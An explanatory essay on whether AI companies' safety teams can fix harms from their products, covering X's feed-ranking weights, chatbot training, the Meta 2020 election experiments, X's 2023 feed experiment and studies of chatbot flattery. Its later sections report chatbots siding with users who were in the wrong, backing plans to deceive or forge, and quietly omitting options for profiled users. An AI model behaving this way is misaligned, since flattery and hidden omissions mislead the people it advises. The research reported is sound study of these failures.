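# Can AI companies' safety teams fix filter bubbles and other harms their own products cause?

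## The companies, the teams and the products in question

A few companies, known as frontier labs, train the most capable general AI models. Several of them, or the groups that own them, also run the feeds, search engines and chatbots through which hundreds of millions of people get news and advice. Researchers and regulators have tied such products to several kinds of harm. Software that selects items based on a person's past behaviour may narrow the range of information that person sees. The writer Eli Pariser named this a filter bubble around 2010, with Google's search results and Facebook's feed in mind. False claims spread through feeds and appear in chatbots' answers. Chatbots also tend to flatter users in ways that make their advice worse, which is called sycophancy, and some people become emotionally dependent on chatbots.

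AI companies employ staff to make AI safe. Whether those staff can fix the harms their own company's products cause depends first on which company owns each product and who inside that company is allowed to change it.

### Who runs what

At the end of 2026 the ownership of the main products looks like this.

| Company | Feeds and search engines | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Google (its lab is Google DeepMind) | YouTube, Google Search | Gemini |
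| Meta | Facebook, Instagram, Threads | Meta AI |
| SpaceX (its lab is SpaceXAI, formerly xAI) | X | Grok |
| OpenAI | none | ChatGPT |
| Anthropic | none | Claude |

X, formerly Twitter, has changed hands more than the others. Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which already owned X, merged with SpaceX early in 2026 and took the name SpaceXAI in July (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). In the filing for its share sale, SpaceX calls X "our real-time information, entertainment, and free speech platform" and describes Grok's integration with it as an advantage. Social Media Today, citing the filing, reported that in March 2026 X had about 550 million users and Grok had 117 million monthly users.

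OpenAI ran a feed in its video app Sora but has closed the app, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Its reach now comes from ChatGPT. In July the company announced that it had passed one billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). By December more than 1.2 billion people were using ChatGPT each week, over 100 million of them on paid plans, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report.

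Of these companies, only Google, Meta and SpaceX own the kind of feeds that led people to worry about filter bubbles. A researcher at Anthropic or OpenAI cannot change what YouTube recommends. For those two companies, the worry is instead that a chatbot's answers may narrow its users' views. Even at the other three, working for the company that owns a feed does not necessarily give a safety team control over it. At Google, for example, DeepMind develops Gemini, while YouTube handles the ranking of videos.

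### How a feed is ranked

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items each user sees. X's is the easiest to describe because the company publishes much of the code. X (2026) describes the general design in the documentation for "For You", the default feed. A fuller release in August 2026 added the model configuration and details of the core ranking system, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

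When a user opens the feed, the system gathers a few thousand candidate posts, by the count in JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's walk-through of the August code. Some candidates come from accounts the user follows. Others come from a search across the whole of X for posts that match the user's record of engagement, meaning measured use such as likes, replies and time spent looking. A model then estimates, for each candidate, how likely this particular user is to take each of about sixty actions: like the post, reply to it, copy its link, block its author, report it. The system multiplies each probability by a fixed number, the weight of that action, and adds up the products:

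score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

Actions such as liking and sharing carry positive weights, while muting, blocking and reporting carry negative ones. The posts with the highest scores go to the top.

The example below shows how much the result depends on the weights. It uses four weights that JOPR found in the August code. The two posts and their probabilities are invented.

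| Action | Weight | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% → +0.050 | 4% → +0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% → +0.050 | 4% → +0.200 |
| Copy link | 20 | 0.1% → +0.020 | 0.1% → +0.020 |
| Report | −234 | 0.01% → −0.023 | 0.03% → −0.070 |
| Score | | 0.097 | 0.170 |

The user is less than half as likely to like post B as post A, and three times as likely to report it. Post B still ranks well above post A because the user is four times as likely to reply to it. If an engineer halves the weight of a reply to 2.5, the scores become 0.072 for A and 0.070 for B, and A moves above B without anyone retraining the model or removing a post.

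The weights multiply predictions about one viewer, not counts of what other people have done. After the August release, some users divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. JOPR shows that this is a misreading. Reports are rare, so their predicted probability is tiny and needs a large weight to have any effect.

The algorithm then adjusts the summed scores. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep only 75% of their score. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5%, and a third keeps even less. Another step spreads out posts that are too similar. These last two steps vary the authors and content a user sees, but not necessarily the political opinions. The 75% rule favours accounts the user already follows.

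This design could create a filter bubble. It uses the user's history twice, first to search for candidates and then to make predictions, so a person who has only engaged with one side of a dispute may be offered more of that side at both stages. The design alone cannot establish whether feeds narrow people's information to any great extent, which is an empirical question.

X says it has removed every "hand-engineered feature" from the system, so the model learns from behaviour what is relevant to each user. People still choose the weights, and X changes them often. According to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* by Mick, a user who follows each release of the code, the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 in early December. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* had already said, about an earlier version of the formula,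 that platforms adjust such weights frequently. Google and Meta have described their recommender systems in broadly similar terms but have not published comparable numbers.

### How a chatbot is shaped

A chatbot writes its own answers instead of sorting other people's posts, and its developers shape most of its behavior before release. The underlying model first learns to predict the next word in a vast body of text, and post-training then turns it into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes ChatGPT's post-training. Engineers first trained the model on examples of ideal responses written by people or existing models. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model answered prompts, the training system rated the answers, and updates to the model made highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

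The ratings come from reward signals, which are scores that the model is trained to increase. OpenAI says its considerations include whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec (its published account of how its models should behave), and whether users like them. Each signal is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developer wants. For example, a thumbs-up records that a user was pleased with an answer, which does not always mean the answer did them good.

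Training a model with reward signals resembles ranking a feed in that people choose what to measure and how heavily each measure counts. A feed applies its weights every time it ranks, so an engineer can change a number and see a different order almost at once. The weights on reward signals take effect during training, where they interact, and nobody can tell from the numbers alone how the model will behave. Developers have to train the model and then test it. They do have one quicker tool, the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message, which they can edit without retraining.

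OpenAI said in May 2025 that it tested new models in several stages. In offline evaluations, it ran the model on fixed sets of questions in areas such as mathematics, coding and conversation. Experienced staff also talked to the model at length to judge its manner. Safety evaluations followed, and then an A/B test, in which a small number of users got the new model while the rest kept the old one. Because users are assigned at random, the company can attribute a difference between the groups to the change. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers people preferred, and patterns of use.

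Feed companies rely on A/B tests in the same way. These tests are about as good as any method in social science for finding out what a change does, but only for the outcomes the company chose to record and only while the test runs. Tracking return visits for two weeks gives little evidence of whether users ended the year better informed.

### Who can change what

The term "safety team" covers people with quite different powers. Companies divide the work differently and publish little about who can overrule whom, so what follows describes the usual pattern, not any one company's exact structure.

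An alignment team works on making a model pursue the goals and behave in the ways its developer intends. Its members can propose new training data and reward signals, and they may help write the rules of conduct that the model learns. This work applies directly to flattery in a chatbot, but it affects a feed only if the people who run the feed adopt it. Research also does not by itself give anyone a say over a launch. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI was researching emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the checks a new model had to go through.

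A safety evaluation team tests models for danger before release. According to TNW, OpenAI's Preparedness team was responsible for assessing whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and for designing ways to contain them. OpenAI denies a report that it disbanded the team in July 2026. This kind of team comes closest to having a veto, since failing some of its tests can hold up a release. In May 2025, the tests that could block a release at OpenAI dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, along with severe risks such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. The company also tested answers on suicide and health. It used its tests for hallucination (confident falsehood) and deception more to track progress than to stop a launch. OpenAI promised to make such behaviour a reason to block a launch after it had to withdraw an update that made ChatGPT markedly more sycophantic.

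A trust and safety team writes and enforces the rules on how people may use a product and what it may show. It can take down a post, put a warning over it or suspend an account. In X's code, a visibility system separate from ranking does this work by letting a post through, covering it with a notice that the user can tap past, or dropping it. The rules are stricter for posts from strangers, and JOPR counted 26 checks that no longer apply once the user follows the author. These powers suit spam and gore better than filter bubbles, where every post may follow the rules and the harm comes from the selection. The two systems can be connected, however. X has begun to label posts that fish for replies, and says its feed ranking gives those posts no credit for predicted replies, though Mick could not confirm that this ranking change was turned on.

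The product team, which on a feed includes the ranking engineers, sets the weights, runs the A/B tests and usually makes the case for launching a change. One adjustment in X's code raises the weight on replies from 5 to 20 for original posts by people the user follows who also follow the user, in the hope of encouraging conversation between acquaintances. No safety rule requires or forbids this. Most decisions about the make-up of a feed are of this kind, and a safety researcher who wants a different make-up generally has to persuade the people responsible for the product's growth.

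### What a "yes" has to establish

The idea that companies' own safety and alignment teams can fix these harms involves five claims. They build on one another, and each has a different kind of evidence.

1. The product causes the harm. People may read one-sided news because a feed selected it for them, or because they went looking for it. Only in the first case does a change to the feed get at the cause.

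2. A technical change reduces the harm. The change might be a new set of ranking weights, a label on false posts or a different reward signal. The test is whether people end up better informed or less dependent, which is harder to measure than whether the software's output has changed.

3. The company will make the change and keep it. A repair may cost engagement, and so revenue. Somebody with the authority to accept that cost has to do so, and go on doing so after the next reorganization or bad quarter.

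4. What remains is not beyond technical repair. Some of the harm may come from users' own preferences, from politics or from loneliness, and there may be disagreement about what a healthy feed or a good answer would even look like.

5. Outsiders can verify the result. The company holds the data, runs the tests and chooses what to publish. Users, researchers and regulators need some way of telling a real repair from an announcement of one.

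## Do social media feeds trap people in filter bubbles?

In *The Filter Bubble* (2011), Eli Pariser argued that internet companies work out who people are and what they like, show them content to match, and keep adjusting the match. He expected that people would then see fewer opposing views, often without realising that software had made the selection, and that public debate would suffer. As one example, he asked several friends to search Google for "Egypt" during the Egyptian uprising of 2011 and send him their results. One friend's first page had prominent links about the uprising, and another's had none.

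The filter bubble thesis consists of two claims. Personalised selection may narrow what people see, and this narrowing may change what they think or how they feel about people who disagree with them. Each claim needs its own evidence, because people can see a narrower range of posts without changing their minds.

### Three ways to see only one side

A filter bubble forms when personalised software narrows what a person sees. An echo chamber is any setting in which people mostly hear views like their own, whatever the cause. Selective exposure is people's tendency to choose information that agrees with their views, as when a conservative buys a conservative newspaper. Filter bubbles, selective exposure and ordinary friendships can all create echo chambers.

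Suppose a city is debating whether to charge drivers for entering the centre, and one resident sees only posts against the charge. She may follow as many supporters as opponents but reply mostly to opponents, so the feed ranks supporters' posts too far down for her to reach. She may have followed only opponents from the start. Or she may follow old school friends who all happen to drive to work and dislike the charge.

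Her screen looks the same in every case, but switching her to a chronological feed would bring back supporters' posts only if the ranking had been hiding them. If she follows nobody who supports the charge, or her friends never post in favour of it, there is nothing to bring back. The ranking is plainly responsible only for the posts it hides. An engineer could still insert posts from supporters she does not follow, but that would override her choices rather than correct a distortion of them.

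The example assumes that she found the accounts she follows by herself. Recommender systems also introduce people to new accounts, and if she found some of hers that way, the system partly influenced those choices.

Selective exposure was already strong when Pariser's idea was spreading. In *Filter bubbles, echo chambers, and online news consumption*, Flaxman, Goel and Rao (2016) studied the browsing records of 50,000 active news readers in the United States from spring 2013. Articles reached through search engines and social media were somewhat more segregated by politics. But people did most of their reading by going straight to the websites of mainstream outlets, often of one political leaning, without a recommender system.

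### Search engines and YouTube

Pariser's Egypt test was easy to repeat, and others got different results. In 2011 the journalist Jacob Weisberg asked five people with different politics to search for two politicians, a budget plan and "Obamacare". Their search results differed only slightly, and not in ways that matched their politics. Both tests involved only a handful of people, so neither is strong evidence.

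Later researchers used larger and more controlled tests, known as audits. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) cites four audits of Google Search and YouTube as finding little evidence of filter bubbles. In the most recent of the four, Matter and Hodler (2025) created artificial users with different browsing habits and political leanings and had them enter the same queries during the 2020 US election. Google favoured local news and sites the user had visited before, but it did not generally favour sites that shared the user's politics. A person who reads only partisan sites could still get more of them because of those earlier visits.

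Experiments by Epstein and Robertson (2015) showed that the order of search results can shift political preferences. An order that is the same for everyone could do this too, which would be a reason to worry about search engines even without the personalisation that filter bubbles depend on.

On YouTube, it is hard to separate the effect of recommendations from what viewers wanted anyway. Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) used bots that first copied the viewing histories of real people. Some bots then kept copying the person, while others watched only what YouTube recommended. On average, the recommendations led to less partisan viewing than the real people's own choices did, and the difference was largest for the heaviest consumers of partisan videos. The result applies to YouTube after it changed its recommendations in 2019, and it concerns only what appears on the screen, since bots cannot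 show how recommendations affect people's opinions.

Liu and colleagues (2025) built a video site that looked like YouTube and, in four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants, gave people either balanced or slanted recommendations. Even strongly slanted recommendations had little effect on people's views about policy. But the exposure was short, and Pariser was worried about years of it.

### Facebook during the 2020 election

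The largest experiments on feeds took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US presidential election. Academics designed them with researchers at Meta and had the final say over the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block publication. But Michael Wagner, a professor whose job was to observe the collaboration, concluded that Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that limited the academics' independence, as Iyer (2023) notes in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. Wagner also called the studies rigorous and carefully checked.

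*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) measured how one-sided people's feeds were, using data on all active adult users in the United States. Facebook's software estimated each user's politics on a scale from left to right, and gave each page or group the average score of its audience. The median user got 50.4% of what they saw from sources that leaned their own way and 14.7% from sources that leaned the other way. About one user in five got more than three quarters of their feed from like-minded sources. These figures classify posts by source rather than subject, so a cousin's wedding photographs count as like-minded content if the cousin has the same politics. Only around 7% of what the median user saw was political, and a similar share was news.

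These figures show a moderate echo chamber but not who created it, a question the experiments help answer. Invitations appeared at the top of 14.6 million Facebook users' feeds, and about 194,000 people, or 1.3%, agreed to take part. The researchers randomly assigned participants to an ordinary feed or an altered one from 24 September to 23 December 2020. One altered feed showed posts in chronological order, another removed reshared content, and a third ranked all posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups lower. The final sample for the third was 23,377 users. The table shows the results on Facebook.

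| | Ordinary feed | Chronological order | No reshared posts | Fewer like-minded sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share from like-minded sources | 53.7% | 48.1% | 51.1% | 36.2% |
| Share from cross-cutting sources | 20.7% | 18.7% | 19.7% | 27.9% |
| Content from untrustworthy sources | – | up 68.8% | down 30.6% | down 28% (repeat posters of misinformation) |
| Detectable effect on affective polarization | – | none | none | none |

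*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) compared ranked feeds with chronological ones. In the chronological feed, the share of content from like-minded sources was 5.6 percentage points lower, a drop of about a tenth. The share from cross-cutting sources also fell, by two points, although it should have risen if the ranking had been hiding opposing views. Moderate friends and sources with politically mixed audiences made up the difference. Most of the one-sidedness therefore remained without the ranking, because it came from the people and pages that users were already connected to.

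The evidence is less reassuring for political news alone. Another team in the project compared who could have seen links to political news, who did see them, and who clicked or reacted. Liberals and conservatives were further apart at each successive stage, and the researchers concluded that the algorithm and users' own behaviour both contributed. The separation was greater for links posted by pages and groups than for links posted by friends. Political news made up only about 4% of what people saw, so a strong effect on political news is compatible with a weak effect on the whole feed.

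The experiments changed people's behaviour on the site far more than their opinions. Those in the chronological group spent about a fifth less time on Facebook than those with the ordinary feed, judging by figures in the Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023). They also saw 43% fewer uncivil posts. Yet the researchers found no significant change in people's political knowledge, their positions on issues or their affective polarization, the gap between how warmly they feel towards their own political side and towards the other.

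*Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) found that removing reshared posts cut more than half of the political news from people's feeds, including news from reliable outlets, and left participants knowing less about current events. Their political attitudes did not detectably change. Another experiment in the project, *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, removed political advertisements and found no detectable effect on polarization either.

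Showing people fewer like-minded sources was the most direct way to counter an echo chamber, and it changed the feed the most. Nyhan and colleagues measured eight attitudes, including affective polarization, extremity of views and belief in false claims, and found no measurable effect on any of them. They could rule out effects as large as 0.12 standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally considered small. They also looked for groups of users who had responded differently and found none. However, when participants did see like-minded posts, they commented on and reshared them at a higher rate than people with ordinary feeds did.

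### How much the null results rule out

Feeds could affect politics even if changing one feed for three months has no detectable effect. According to Cunningham (2023), participants had been in the experiments for about six weeks when they answered the average survey question, and the experiments could have missed an effect on affective polarization of up to about 0.03 standard deviations. In the United States, affective polarization has risen by about 1.1 standard deviations over forty years. An experiment that alters one person's feed leaves out the influence of friends and relatives whose feeds stay the same, and of the person's earlier years on the site. Cunningham's rough guess is that the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times what such experiments measure. At 20 times, an undetected effect of 0.03 would be 0.6 standard deviations, more than half of the forty-year rise.

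Cunningham acknowledges that the multiplier is a guess. He also doubts, on other grounds, that social media caused most of the rise, which began well before these products existed. His calculation shows only that the experiments cannot settle the question. They do give good evidence that changing how one person's feed is ranked for a few weeks will not make that person noticeably warmer towards political opponents.

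Nyhan and colleagues also raise the possibility that reducing people's exposure to like-minded sources calms them less than increasing it would inflame them. Their experiment could not detect such a difference because, for ethical reasons, it only reduced exposure.

### The emergency measures

Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking to limit the spread of false claims of voter fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) objected that these changes overlapped with the chronological-feed experiment and that its published report did not mention them. Guess and colleagues had reported that people with the ranked feed saw 40.9% less untrustworthy content than people with the chronological feed. (The table gives the same gap as 68.8% more on the chronological feed.) Using separate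 data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the untrustworthy share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24% after the election. Much of the ranked feed's apparent advantage may therefore have come from measures that Meta later withdrew.

The ranking also changed more than once during the experiment. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes twelve of the 63 measures, drawing on a leaked congressional memo that Jackson helped write. One measure pushed down posts containing keywords linked to claims of voter fraud. Meta ended it on 30 November, brought it back after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 and ended it again later that month. Another lowered the ranking of publishers that Facebook rated as poor sources of news.

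The researchers who ran the experiment stood by their methods and results, and said they had always described their findings as more nuanced than Meta made them sound, according to Jackson. They had also warned in their original article that a different ranking system might give different results. Whether Meta told them enough is disputed. Wagner said that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers did not discuss them widely, while Meta said it had been forthcoming, Courthouse News reported.

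Random assignment still makes the experiment a fair comparison between chronological order and the feed Meta was running that autumn, emergency measures included. It cannot show how chronological order would compare with Facebook's ranking in a normal month. The objection is therefore strongest against the idea that Facebook's ranking generally protects people from misinformation. It is weaker against the finding on attitudes, since people in the chronological group saw two thirds more untrustworthy content and their attitudes still did not measurably change. But if Facebook's usual ranking was more divisive than the emergency version, the experiment may have missed an effect that exists in normal times.

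No one can rerun the experiment to find out whether social media feeds trap people in filter bubbles. Munger points out in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that Instagram moved to a much more algorithmic feed in the summer of 2021, under pressure from TikTok. A recommender system has more room to shape what people see when a feed draws many of its posts from strangers than when it mostly reorders posts from friends.

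### Switching the algorithm on: X in 2023

X's "For You" feed includes posts from accounts a user doesn't follow, while its "Following" feed shows posts from followed accounts in chronological order. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues ran an experiment comparing the two feeds without X's help. The polling firm YouGov recruited and surveyed active users in the United States. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the feeds and paid them to stick to it. About seven weeks later, 4,965 people completed a second survey, and 85% of them said they had used their assigned feed most or all of the time.

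This experiment differs from Meta's because its participants did not all start on the same feed. Before it began, 76% were using For You, the default, and 24% had switched to Following. Random assignment therefore tested the effect of switching the algorithm off for the 3,759 people who had been using For You and switching it on for the 1,206 who had been using Following. The table compares the people who had to switch feeds with those in the same starting group who kept theirs.

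| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 points | +0.9 (not significant) |
| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 (not significant) |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 points | −0.8 (not significant) |
| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 points | +0.2 (not significant) |

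Switching the algorithm on moved people's views to the right. The shift was 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21) on an index combining all the questions about policy and current events. Switching it off had no measurable effect, as in the Meta experiments. Neither switch changed affective polarization or party allegiance. The shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed, but the sample was too small to compare these groups reliably.

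An effect of 0.12 is small, but it appeared within seven weeks, and on a platform with hundreds of millions of users a small average shift involves many people. The estimate is not very precise, and it comes from users who had already switched away from the algorithm before the experiment, so they may differ from the majority who never changed the default. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the two groups to match in age, education and similar traits, and the pattern held. They acknowledge that they could not adjust for traits such as a stronger wish to be in control.

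### A tilt more than a bubble

To see what the algorithm was doing, the researchers asked participants to install a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds, For You and Following, and several hundred did. News organizations accounted for 11% of posts in For You, compared with 27% in Following. For You had more posts from entertainment accounts and political activists. It also had a larger share of posts with a conservative slant (17.1%, compared with 14.6%) and a slightly larger share with a liberal slant (33.0%, compared with 32.0%).

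Democrats saw more conservative material in For You than in Following, the opposite of what a filter bubble would produce. Conservative posts made up 9.3% of the political posts in their For You feeds, against 5.4% in their Following feeds. For Republicans and independents, the share also rose, from 52.4% in Following to 54.2% in For You. The algorithm shifted both groups' feeds in the same direction, while the accounts that people followed did much more to separate them. But the algorithm did show each side more posts by its own activists, which is closer to what Pariser described.

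These results don't show that anyone at X intended the tilt. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, told Science Media Centre Spain for *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that it could be a by-product of ranking posts by engagement. On that view, the most engaging political posts on X in 2023 happened to be conservative, and the effect might be reversed in another country. Huszár and colleagues (2022) found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-leaning content even before Elon Musk bought the company. Gauthier and colleagues do not rule out that the owner's preferences also matter. Their figures describe the algorithm of 2023, which X has since rebuilt.

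### Why switching it off changed nothing

Gauthier and colleagues' proposed explanation centers on the accounts people follow. A user switches from the Following feed to For You and begins to see posts by conservative activists she does not follow. She likes some of the posts and follows their authors. If she later switches back to Following, the algorithm no longer chooses the posts she sees. She still sees the activists' posts, in chronological order, because she now follows them, and she appears to have chosen them herself.

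Several findings fit this explanation. People who had the algorithm switched on became more likely to follow conservative activists, but no more likely to follow liberal accounts or news outlets. At the end of the seven weeks, posts by conservative accounts were 9 percentage points more common in their Following feeds than in the feeds of people who had stayed on Following throughout, a relative increase of 60%. People who had long used the algorithm kept following the same accounts after it was switched off.

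The evidence that new follows explain the shift in opinion is weaker than the evidence for the shift itself. Only 2,387 participants let the researchers see whom they followed, and 556 of those had started on the Following feed. The algorithm led fewer than 4% to follow a conservative account when they would otherwise have followed none. Unless many others who already followed conservative accounts added more, new follows can explain only part of the shift, and the posts people saw in For You must have caused some of it directly. A stronger test, which the experiment did not include, would be to remove the accounts the algorithm had introduced and see whether opinions moved back.

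If the explanation is even partly right, it changes how to read the Meta results. The chronological feed of 2020 removed algorithmic ranking, but it still drew on friends, pages and groups that people had gathered during years of that ranking, so any effect the ranking had already had on those lists remained. Facebook's recommendations may have affected lists of friends, whom people often know in person, less than the pages and groups where political news was most segregated.

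Experiments in which people leave a platform remove the accounts as well as the ranking, so one might expect larger effects. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which people who gave up Facebook for a month scored lower on an index of political polarization. Cunningham objects that much of this effect came from a question about how often people had seen news that favoured their own side. The index's two measures of affective polarization showed no significant change. Leaving Facebook clearly changed what people saw, but there is much weaker evidence that it made them feel warmer towards opponents.

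### The version that survives

On the platforms researchers have tested, personalisation does not seal most people off from opposing views, contrary to Pariser's strong claim. Google did not generally sort results by the searcher's politics. YouTube's recommendations were on average less partisan than its users' own choices, and Facebook's ranked feed showed people slightly more from the other side than a chronological feed did. X's ranked feed did the same for Democrats, although it made the political posts that Republicans and independents saw slightly more conservative. The experiments that replaced a platform's own ranking with chronological order do not support the claim that feeds drive hostility between parties, but they were too short to rule out a slow effect.

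The evidence still supports a narrower claim, that a ranking can favour some kinds of source over others for everybody, shift opinions on current issues by a small amount within weeks, and influence whom people choose to follow. The best evidence for these effects comes from an experiment on one platform in one summer, but unlike the other experiments, it tested what happens when people who have not been using an algorithm start to use one.

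If a feed's ranking influences which accounts people follow, the company could prevent some of that influence by changing the ranking before they build their lists, but a later change would leave the lists in place. To undo the earlier influence, the company would have to remove or show less from accounts that users now regard as their own choice, and it would need a way to tell which of them people would have found without its help.

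## Do chatbots narrow what their users see and believe?

A chatbot writes its answers instead of ranking existing posts, so any narrowing comes from which arguments those answers include or leave out and which side they favor.

Suppose the resident who dislikes her city's plan to charge drivers asks a chatbot about it. If she mentions her dislike, the chatbot may agree and list reasons why she is right, which is sycophancy. If she doesn't, it may still use a stored note that she runs a shop and drives to work, and write mostly about the costs to shopkeepers and drivers. Adapting output to an individual in this way is called personalization. Or the chatbot may give her the same four points it gives everyone else in the city. If many people's views or writing converge because they use the same model, this is called homogenization.

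Sycophancy and personalization drive people's views apart, because supporters and opponents of the charge who ask the same question each get an answer closer to what they already thought. Homogenization has the opposite effect. If everyone in the city reads the same four points, both sides at least share a set of arguments, but everyone misses any argument left out of the four.

Researchers can compare a ranked feed with a chronological one. Chatbots have no equivalent baseline, so researchers have compared them with advice from people, a less flattering chatbot, the same chatbot without the user's history, and no chatbot at all. Some findings seem to conflict because the studies made different comparisons.

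### Flattery in a quarrel

The clearest evidence of harm concerns personal disputes. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how readily 11 models from seven developers endorse what a user has done. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers picked only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. Across the study's tests, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They sometimes endorsed plans to deceive an employer or forge a signature.

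The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read one reply, which either affirmed their behaviour or questioned it. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own over eight turns with a chatbot that the researchers had made either flattering or unflattering. The flattering version endorsed users about as often as commercial models do. The table compares people who got flattering replies with those who got unflattering ones.

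| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or a neutral tone | 804 | up 62% | down 28% |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | up 43% | down 21% |
| Own dispute, live chat | 800 | up 25% | down 10% |

Repair meant apologising, trying to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. The effects were smallest when people discussed their own lives, but even then their belief that they were right rose by about one point on a seven-point scale. Neither a neutral tone nor a label saying the reply came from an AI measurably reduced the effect.

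An earlier version of the paper, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) released under the same title, suggests how this happens. The flattering chatbot mentioned the other person in the dispute less often and was less likely to raise that person's point of view. Users therefore saw less of the other side, as Pariser feared would happen with feeds. Participants still rated its replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. That preference matters because developers use people's ratings in training.

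These experiments measured people's intentions immediately after one exchange, and nobody checked who later apologised. Because every participant received some advice, the experiments also can't show whether consulting an ordinary chatbot leaves people more stubborn than consulting nobody.

### What a stored profile adds

Cheng and colleagues' chatbots had no information about a user beyond the current conversation, whereas commercial chatbots increasingly carry information from one conversation to the next. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (Karadal and Keküllüoğlu, 2025) compared two ChatGPT features that do this: custom instructions, which users write about themselves, and memory, which saves details from their chats. The researchers gave ChatGPT a user's views on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination, either Republican-leaning or Democratic-leaning, and then asked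 eight questions about other subjects in new chats. Answers mentioned "economy" and "local" more often when the views were Republican-leaning, and "democracy" and "global" more often when they were Democratic-leaning. Both features had similar effects. The test involved three accounts and one model, GPT-4o, so it shows that such tailoring occurs but not how common it is.

For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected real conversations from 38 students at American colleges. Over two weeks, the students asked an average of 90 everyday questions each, using a chatbot the researchers had built on GPT 4.1 Mini. The researchers then gave five models ten accounts of personal conflicts, again adapted from Reddit posts in which readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each model answered with no personal information, with a student's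 full conversation history, and with a short memory profile drawn from that history. An answer counted as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the user had done something wrong.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without personal information | Change with full history (percentage points) | Change with memory profile (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
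| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

For three of the models, a summary of the conversations raised agreement much more than the conversations themselves, although it contained less information. The summary came with an instruction to personalize the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that such instructions matter more than what the model knows about the user. GPT 5.1, the newest of the five models, showed no significant change, which suggests that a model can have a memory without flattering the user more. Llama and Gemini became more agreeable even after long, unrelated conversations written by a machine, so some of the effect has nothing to do with the user.

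The students also read short explanations of policies on ten political topics, which the models wrote with and without their conversation history, and rated how closely each matched their views. The history affected the ratings only when the model had guessed the student's politics correctly, raising them by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. Claude Sonnet 4 guessed at least roughly right for 45% of students and GPT 4.1 Mini for 71%, from conversations that were mostly about coursework and daily life. The study did not test whether the students' opinions or behaviour changed.

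Wang, Wu and colleagues (August 2026) ran a larger test of 13 models, this time without real users, in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*. To measure narrowing, they combined 50 invented people with 100 requests for advice, pooled all the options the models offered, and marked which ones would be useful to each person. On average, the models mentioned 81% of the options useful to a person when they had no personal information, 43% when they had a profile, and 40% when they had a profile and retrieved memories. The missing options varied with traits such as gender, age and physical health, so two people who asked the same question would miss different options, with no sign that anything had been left out.

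Wang and colleagues also scored how well the models avoided tilting answers towards the user's preferences. The average score fell from 87 out of 100 when the models had no personal information to 25 when they had both a profile and memories. When the researchers reversed the preference in a profile, 95% of the answers reversed with it. Asking the models to first consider whether the personal details were relevant removed most of the needless references to them, but restored few of the missing options. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, mentioned 22% of the useful options without this instruction and 36% with it, compared with 71% when it had no personal details.

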